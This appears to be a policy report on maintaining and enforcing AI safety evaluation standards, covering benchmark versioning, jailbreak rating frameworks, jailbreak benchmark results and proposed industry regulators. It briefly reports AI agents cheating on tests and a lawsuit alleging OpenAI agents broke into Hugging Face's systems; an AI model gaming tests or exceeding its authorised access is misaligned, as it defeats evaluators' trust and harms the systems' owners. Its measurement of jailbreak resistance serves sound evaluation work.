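The simplest remedy is a version number. SecureBio's virology questions have appeared in sets of 322, 350 and 279, so the test's name alone does not identify which questions a model answered. A version number is most useful if it also shows how much has changed. Software companies often call a small correction version 1.1 and a major change version 2.0. Testers could similarly reserve a new whole number for changes that prevent old scores from being compared with new ones.

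For a major change, the developer should run the old and new tests together for a while. Suppose the developer in the laboratory troubleshooting example replaces its 120 questions with a harder set. The old model scored 40% on the old questions, and a new model scores 42% on the harder ones. If the developer also runs the old model on the harder questions and it scores only 24%, readers can see that the new model is much better. Without that result, the two models would look about equally capable.

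The 55% safety threshold is also tied to the old questions. It came from 12 biologists who answered them, and they might average only 35% on the harder set. The new model's 42% would then be above expert level, even though it is well below the old threshold. The developer would have to test biologists on the new questions or also run the new model on the old ones, and either would take time and money.

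OpenAI did part of this in August by running older models on its current tests. It used the latest versions of those models, so their scores may differ from the ones it published at launch. Customers can use the results to compare the current products. To connect the new results with the old system cards, OpenAI would also need to test the versions it originally released.

Contamination also makes a test outdated, and testers can guard against it by keeping some questions private. Scale AI's *Fortress*, which tests safeguards against requests related to national security, has more than 1,010 harmful prompts, of which 500 are public. The company also uses a private set for its rankings.

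An outside tester can go further by keeping every question private and testing many companies' models itself. The security company Gray Swan does this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models in its test of safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 the tracker listed a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can compare these figures more safely than scores from two companies' own reports. But private questions can still become too easy, and outsiders have to trust Gray Swan to disclose any changes.

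A standard benefits from a change log, a dated list of what changed and why. SecureBio promises to keep one for its assessment practices and to publish corrections if it finds errors in its reports or changes its mind. A good log would also record whether earlier results remain valid, since readers cannot always tell from a list of edits.

### The FMF's jailbreak rating framework

The same problem affects ratings. One example is the FMF's Jailbreak Rating Framework, a method for rating jailbreaks of hacking safeguards. The FMF had released version 1.0 by 9 November 2026, when Kumari reported on it in *Explained*.

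According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors score a jailbreak from zero to three in each of four categories. Capability gain (beyond what other models and tools already allow) and capability scope (the range of attacks it works for) measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Assessors combine the scores into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may add little capability, because criminals can already buy that service.

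The baseline for capability gain moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrated this in an early draft of a similar scale, published in July 2026, using Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. A jailbreak with the same result would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

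Rating jailbreaks against the tools available at the time is sensible for a security team deciding what to fix today, but it makes trends hard to track. Suppose a company reports ten critical jailbreaks in 2026 and two in 2028. Its safeguards may have improved, or jailbreaks may be rated less severe because attackers have better tools elsewhere. The company could distinguish these explanations by also rating the 2028 jailbreaks against the 2026 baseline. At a minimum, every rating needs a date and a record of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

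The FMF's tests of the framework will also examine whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. When it compares different assessors' ratings, simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose two assessors each rate 40 of 50 jailbreaks as low and ten as high. Even if they assigned those ratings at random, they would agree about 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

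$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the assessors agreed on 70% of the jailbreaks, kappa would be only 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.06. The Frontier Model Forum does not specify in its announcement how much agreement would be enough.

The FMF will review outside comments on the framework with its members and include relevant suggestions in an updated version. It also plans to revise the framework as new jailbreaks appear and the evidence improves. According to Tom's Hardware, the FMF advises people not to rely on the framework yet.

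### AILuminate and anonymous results

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, was more cautious about publishing results from a draft. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced version 0.5 of the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, dated October 2025. The benchmark compares a system's safety score on ordinary harmful prompts with its score when testers add jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap.

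MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that all 39 text models tested scored lower on safety under jailbreak attack than in the ordinary test. Their scores fell by an average of 19.81%, and 35 received a lower grade. The report does not name the models, so customers cannot use the results to choose a product, but a poor grade from a test that is still changing does not harm the companies.

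The error rates make anonymity easier to defend. An AI model judges the answers, and MLCommons reports a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts. If those rates are the shares of harmful and harmless answers, respectively, that the judge gets wrong, it would catch about 83 of the harmful answers and wrongly flag about 267 harmless ones, so the system would appear to fail about 350 times instead of 100.

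MLCommons used the same judge for the ordinary and jailbreak tests so that the two scores would be comparable. But a more accurate judge in a later version could raise this system's score from 65% to 90% without any change in the system. MLCommons would then need to regrade some of the old answers with the new judge, or readers would think the system had become safer.

Its grades also depend on a reference system. "Very Good" means somewhat better than that reference, so replacing the reference could change a grade even if the score stayed the same. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026.

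### Actual review cycles

The table compares the arrangements for revising six standards, drafts and benchmarks.

| Standard | Owner | What would trigger a revision | Timetable | Who may comment | Last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting tiers | FMF | Research on hazards, more capable models or new evaluation methods | "Regular review and updates", with no date | Anyone, but with no formal comment period | None since March 2025 |
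| Jailbreak rating framework | FMF | New jailbreaks, better evidence or outside comments | Comments until 21 December 2026; no date for the next version | Outside experts and organisations | Version 1.0, autumn 2026 |
| STREAM | Its eight authors | New best practices | None | Researchers, practitioners and regulators | Version 1, August 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST | Comments on the draft | Comments closed 31 March 2026; no date for a final version | Anyone | Draft of January 2026, still a draft in June |
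| Outline of an AI testing standard | NIST, then ISO and IEC | Comments, then decisions by national standards bodies | Comments on the outline closed 12 September 2025; periodic review if it becomes an ISO standard | Anyone at first; national bodies later | Outline of 2025 |
| AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | MLCommons | Progress from draft to full version | Version 1.0 planned for the first quarter of 2026 | Members of its open working groups | Version 0.5, October 2025 |

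The tiers have the weakest arrangement for revision. The Frontier Model Forum recognised in March 2025 that the guidelines would need to change with evaluation methods, but it set no date for a review and named nobody to start one. Its September 2026 list of publications includes no revised edition, and none seems to have appeared since.

The FMF released eight other issue briefs and five technical reports between the publication of the tiers and September 2026. It tends to write new documents instead of reissuing old ones, and it called its April 2025 report on capability assessments a snapshot because the science was advancing quickly. New briefs are useful, but readers have to work out for themselves whether the older advice still applies. The jailbreak framework is a clear improvement on the tiers because it has a version number and a comment deadline.

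Comment periods also differ in how much the public can learn from them. NIST gave people 60 days to respond to AI 800-2 but did not plan to publish the responses. It said all submissions on the testing standard would become part of the public record. The FMF has not promised to publish comments on the jailbreak framework. If the comments stay private, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the members rejected a suggestion because it was wrong or inconvenient.

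### Slow consensus and fast revision

NIST's testing standard is on the slowest route. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) sets out the steps. After collecting comments on the outline, NIST will write a full draft and ask for comments again. It will then submit the text to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the draft and its international counterpart accepts it, national standards bodies will negotiate the final text.

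NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that. ISO, the international standards organisation, reviews each of its standards at least once every five years and then confirms, revises or withdraws it. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubled only once a year, it would increase 32-fold in five years.

NIST therefore plans to leave out detailed technical rules and concentrate on definitions and a general method for choosing tests. Such material goes out of date more slowly than a benchmark, which is the best argument for the slow route. For example, people in AI use "red teaming" in several ways, some of which conflict with its meaning in other fields. An agreed definition could remain useful through many generations of models. International agreement could also spare a company from describing the same test differently in each country.

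The Frontier Model Forum (2025) strongly supported the international route in its comment on the outline, but asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It gave the example of a system that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Testers know the system's inputs, its intended outputs, and roughly what could go wrong, but they cannot list everything someone might ask a general-purpose model to do. The Forum proposed putting the extra guidance in an appendix that builds on existing standards.

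The argument for revising standards quickly is that an old one may do harm. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) argue that rigid standards could hold back better methods. A developer might keep running an outdated test because the standard mentions it, and spend less on a new test that the standard does not recognise. Contamination also makes benchmarks less reliable over time, so following the same rules can produce worse evidence each year.

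Paskov and colleagues proposed a standing group of independent researchers, within the bodies that the European Union's AI Act created, to maintain and update standards for evaluations. They suggested four lasting aims: a test should measure what it claims to measure, its results should be informative about the real world, other people should be able to reproduce those results, and different organisations should be able to run the test without rebuilding it. The group could keep those aims while changing the recommended methods.

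Revising standards quickly also has risks. A company could support a rule change just after its model has done badly, or revise a test so often that nobody can follow its results. McCaslin and colleagues address a similar problem within a single evaluation. For full credit under STREAM, developers must disclose whether they preregistered what results would change their conclusions, either publicly or with a credible third party. They may change their interpretation later, but they should say so. The owner of a standard could similarly announce changes before developers test the models those changes will apply to.

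Different parts of a standard need revising at different speeds. Advice to report the number of questions, the model version and the safeguards in place is unlikely to change much in five years, but advice on how to report an agent's tools or token budget may need to change within months. It would make sense to put the first kind of advice in a stable main text and the second in an appendix with its own version number, much as the FMF suggested for NIST's standard.

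### What a sound review cycle would specify

A standard should say who decides on revisions and by when. For the fast-changing appendix, an annual review is a reasonable starting point, with an earlier review if certain events occur. Those events need to be specific enough for outsiders to tell when they have happened. For example, an early review could be triggered when two developers replace a test that the standard uses as an example, or when agents are found to have cheated on a type of test the standard covers. A trigger such as "when evaluation methods evolve" is too vague.

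The standard's owner should publish a draft, leave enough time for comments, and explain the main reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Sixty days would match NIST's practice. An urgent correction could take effect sooner, with comments afterwards. Outside assessors and independent researchers should have some say in the decision, because member companies have an interest in how much they must disclose.

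A new edition also needs a transition. Developers should know which edition applies to a model they are already testing. If results under the two editions can't be compared directly, developers should publish both for at least one release. For hazardous tests, a government institute could review both sets of results privately and confirm how much they differ. The old edition should remain available so readers can interpret old reports.

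Finally, the standard could have an expiry date. If the FMF had set the tiers to expire after one year, it would have had to confirm, revise or withdraw them in March 2026. Confirming them might have taken only a short note, but developers would have known that somebody had checked whether the advice still worked for agents.

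## What could enforce a voluntary standard

Even a well-maintained standard has no effect on a developer that ignores it. No court will fine a company for omitting a human baseline from a model report if the company never promised to include one. But journalists can embarrass the company, an industry body can expel it, and customers can buy a competitor's model. If the company has misled people, a regulator may be able to act under existing consumer-protection laws.

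### Ratings, press criticism and membership

Public criticism is the easiest kind of pressure to apply, since anyone can read a model report and complain about it. It appears to have prompted Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's fuller report on Muse Spark, though Google may have planned to publish anyway, and Meta may have been responding to California's reporting law, which took effect before its report came out.

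Criticism works best on omissions that are easy to notice. The press is more likely to cover a missing safety report than a report that leaves out the number of test runs. Poor ratings have also had little visible effect on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

An industry body can enforce a standard by threatening to exclude companies that break it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could make following its reporting tiers a condition of membership, and a company that didn't follow them would lose access to the confidential exchange of findings. But the FMF would then be expelling one of its six funders. Exclusion may also do a company little harm. xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the FMF in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, and it still sells its models.

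The White House accord of September 2026 brought in xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. The companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

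The deadlines help, because in January a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is. But none of the accord's four steps requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

### Customers, insurers and investors

Private contracts can make a voluntary standard close to compulsory. For example, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require shops that take cards to follow a security standard written by the card industry. They impose this requirement through the banks that process the payments. A shop that refuses can have to pay fees and eventually lose the ability to take cards, which few shops can do without.

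Few buyers have that much power over an AI developer. Business customers may already encourage some openness, but even a large bank accounts for only a small part of a big developer's sales. Cloud platforms are better placed because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models, and each could refuse to list any model that lacks a report meeting STREAM's minimum requirements. They would have to be willing to meet the same requirements for their own models.

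Governments are also large customers. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to ask suppliers of large language models for documents such as model cards. The office wanted politically neutral models, so it did not ask for tests of dangerous capabilities. Adding a few questions about those tests would be a fairly small change, and suppliers would probably give the same document to their other customers.

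An insurer could charge a hospital less if the hospital's AI supplier reported its safety tests properly. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s when they backed the laboratory now called UL, which tested electrical equipment. Those insurers had many past fires to learn from, but AI insurers have few past losses to study, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

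Financial firms have had more visible influence in Washington than on model reports. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that a US government proposal in July for a new AI regulator was partly a response to Wall Street's worries about cyberattacks. The proposal would have given the financial industry a role in setting safety standards.

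Investors can demand information too, and a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its important risks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". It also describes a class action against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a California law on computer access, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If such cases succeed, developers will have a stronger reason to test carefully, but their lawyers may advise them to publish less.

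### Misleading statements and the FTC inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-based security scanners detected weapons. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to make unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

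The same reasoning could apply to a model report. Suppose a developer advertises that it follows STREAM in full, but its report leaves out half of the required information. A hospital that chose the model because of the advertisement might have been misled. If the developer had never mentioned STREAM, the same report would be much harder to challenge. Consumer law is therefore better at enforcing promises than at requiring disclosures that developers never promised. Developers have made few promises precise enough to enforce.

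*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) argues that the companies' public commitments under the White House accord give the FTC a basis to act if they break them. This is plausible for a clear promise, such as hiring an outside auditor by a given date. It would be much easier to dispute whether a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls.

The FTC has begun to examine AI companies' safety practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending demands to both companies. The agency was investigating possible consumer-protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other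 AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

None of this shows that either company did anything wrong. The FTC sends such demands to find out whether there has been a violation, and it can close an inquiry without bringing a case. It has not said whether it is comparing the companies' model reports with their internal test results.

Even if the FTC found a statement misleading, it usually could not fine the company for a first offence of this kind. It normally seeks an order to stop, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The order could last many years and require accurate statements about safety tests, but it would apply only to that company.

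### The threat of export controls

The strongest pressure on AI developers in 2026 came from export control law, which does not concern reporting. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). That month the government also applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models, and the government worked with the company on better security before they returned, according to Fortune (2026).

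OpenAI then made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Claims Journal reports that both companies complained that the government's moves were excessive. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight has a good reason to cooperate with even a voluntary review.

This kind of pressure can change a release without the public learning anything about the test results. It is also hard to predict, because the government has kept its framework for reviewing models private. Fortune quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called that decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules. The companies also wanted a more orderly process, which helps explain their interest in a standards body.

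### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US testing organisation in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. The organisation would be funded mainly by the industry and would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

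Under the plan, frontier developers would also be "encouraged" to publish technical details about their models, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

Hassabis expected the US government to oversee the body, and the White House considered a similar idea. By August it had circulated a draft executive order, but the effort stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

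On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

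One news aggregator has since described SAFA as formally launched. No company statement or major news report appears to confirm this, so SAFA is best treated as a plan as of early December 2026. In September the working group was still discussing who might lead it, and the companies had not approached everyone on the list.

SAFA would have four main jobs, according to 李:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
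- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The third job could matter most for model reports. SAFA could turn a vague promise to publish safety results into a list of required facts, perhaps by adopting STREAM, though nothing reported so far indicates that it will.

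The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had the resources for increasingly complicated evaluations, and wanted to supplement its work. The companies had also not settled how to divide the work between SAFA and CAISI or who could join. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, but those developers might be added later if their models became capable enough.

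The most important gap is what happens when a member fails to meet the standard. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. SAFA could warn the company privately, publish the failure, refuse to certify the model or expel the company. Members could also sign a contract that allowed SAFA to fine them. A football league can fine its clubs this way because a club that left would have nobody to play against, but a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its model.

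### Where FINRA gets its power

The companies have taken the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and licenses people who sell securities. Member fees fund it, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

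FINRA is a membership organization whose power comes from federal law. A 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their members. The law now requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join such an association. FINRA is the only one for general brokers, so a firm it expels can no longer do that business.

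The government also supervises FINRA through the SEC, which must approve most of its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Even a private regulator with a clear basis in law may therefore need government involvement before it can close a business.

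| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Federal statute | Voluntary at first, with legal force later | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that serve the public | Testing eventually compulsory for frontier models in the US market | Undecided |
| Government oversight | SEC | US government | None planned |
| Consequence of failure | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Eventually, no deployment in the United States | Not announced |

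SAFA would have no statute behind it and no compulsory membership. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But the existing law covers securities, not language models, so the White House could not easily use the SEC to give SAFA legal backing. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before SAFA could punish a developer that had not agreed to its rules.

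An organization's size also affects how easily it can expel a member. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and carry on as before. If SAFA started with three members and expelled one, it would lose a third of its membership and probably a lot of its funding.

### The case for self-regulation

The best argument for self-regulation is that AI companies employ most of the people who understand the models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer and NIST's former chief AI adviser, calls people who can properly test frontier models the scarcest resource and says this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. An industry-funded body could pay such people well and buy the computing power they need.

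A standards body could also move faster than a legislature. Congress is at an impasse over AI, and even a good law would take time to write. The body could change a reporting rule within weeks of discovering that agents had cheated on a type of test. It could also fix a rule that turned out to be slightly wrong, which is much harder to do with a statute.

Self-regulation also doesn't have to be permanent. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the White House accord leaves open turning its steps into law later. A year of practice would give lawmakers some evidence about what works, but they could equally use it as an excuse to do nothing. The companies would also still know more than anyone else about how well the year had gone.

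David Robinson, who formerly led OpenAI's work on safety reports, calls self-policing "no substitute for hard law". He points out in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that companies now release new generations of models weeks apart. This is a good argument for acting before Congress does, but also against letting the companies set the pace.

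According to TechCentral, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a June essay to go beyond self-regulation with a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which would have legal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic is nevertheless helping to plan SAFA. The two positions are compatible if SAFA is a stopgap, but much less so if it makes an agency seem unnecessary.

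### Capture and conflicts of interest

Regulatory capture is when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. SAFA would face an obvious risk of capture from the start, because three of the companies it would judge are designing it and would probably pay for it. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. An agency that gave low ratings could lose business to a competitor that gave higher ones.

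Hassabis proposed a board with a majority of independent technical experts. FINRA similarly requires its public board members to outnumber those from the industry. Such a majority helps, but an independent expert may still hope for a future job or research funding from a developer. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a stronger separation, in which AI companies pay for shared testing tools but funders outside the industry pay the people who define "safe" and "tested".

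The same separation would be useful for reporting standards. Developers could pay for software that fills in the routine parts of a STREAM report, while independent researchers decided what the report had to contain.

Certifying auditors raises another conflict of interest. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which already assesses Anthropic and OpenAI. She has very relevant experience, but if she took the job while still leading METR, she would be advising a body that might certify her own organisation or its competitors. The simplest remedy would be for her to recuse herself from those decisions. It is unclear from the report whether anyone had approached her.

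### Entrenchment and antitrust law

Smaller companies fear that the leading developers will write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Cohere chief executive Aidan Gomez accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

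Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* presents this as a way around the accusation of capture. The exemption protects a five-person start-up, but it does less for a company like Cohere if its next model falls just above a threshold that its larger competitors chose. Giving smaller developers seats on the board and publishing the reasons for the threshold would be better protection. Reporting rules could also impose quite a small burden, since many of STREAM's items take a sentence or two.

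Joint standards can also break antitrust law. US courts usually allow standards that benefit customers, but they look closely at how an organisation wrote them. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. The Court held that their conduct was not immune from antitrust law, even though many local governments routinely adopted the standard.

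An agreement to report the number of questions in a benchmark is unlikely to cause much trouble, because it gives customers more information without limiting what anyone can sell. Penalties are riskier. If SAFA's members agreed not to supply cloud services to a developer that failed, the developer could call it a boycott. Agreeing to delay new models would also be risky, and Hassabis wanted his organisation to be able to coordinate a slowdown if necessary. FINRA has some protection because Congress authorised it and the SEC approves its rules, but SAFA would have none.

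Uncertainty about antitrust law can hinder an agreement even when it is legal. FMF members reportedly limited what they shared about model copying because they were unsure what the law allowed. Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC on joint safety standards would help, as would open meetings and published reasons for each rule in a standard. A company could also adopt the standard on its own, without agreeing to punish companies that don't.

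### Free riders

A company that stays out of SAFA could benefit from the public trust that members build while avoiding the cost. It could also release models sooner. If a member launched a model every eight weeks, a 30-day review would take up more than half the time between launches. Some of that review could overlap with other preparations, but a competitor that skipped it would still have an advantage.

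Hassabis hopes developers will want to take part because being tested will mark them as frontier companies. TechCentral reports that he told Axios it would be a "prestige kind of asset". That may attract an ambitious company with a good safety record, but a company that expects to do badly has less reason to take part.

Compulsory testing for the US market would deal with American free riders and foreign companies that want American customers. It would do little about a Chinese developer that puts its model weights online for anyone to download. Hassabis's plan applies to frontier models from any country, but he has not explained how a US body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

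Some people doubt that a new organisation will help. According to 李, a person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. The FMF already includes three of the new organisation's members, and has had since March 2025 to check whether they follow its reporting tiers.

### What EU and California law already require

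California has made part of safety reporting compulsory. Since January 2026, Senate Bill 53 has required any company that trains a frontier model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

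The law allows companies to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years. The FMF's tiers include neither requirement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

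The European Union's AI Act requires more testing but less public disclosure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data but not their safety results. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

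A voluntary EU code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed model report, and publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office may therefore see details about how a model's capabilities were elicited that outside researchers do not.

Neither law requires a developer to publish a sample question, the number of questions, the human baseline or the elicitation methods. In the laboratory troubleshooting example, the developer could comply in California with a summary that described the biology test and reported that the model had stayed below the threshold. The developer could still decide whether to publish the facts that would let a reader judge that result, such as the 12 biologists and the 200 hours of elicitation.

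More of these voluntary practices may become compulsory. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly, with a new regulator to enforce it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft, a start date or the thresholds for which companies it covers.
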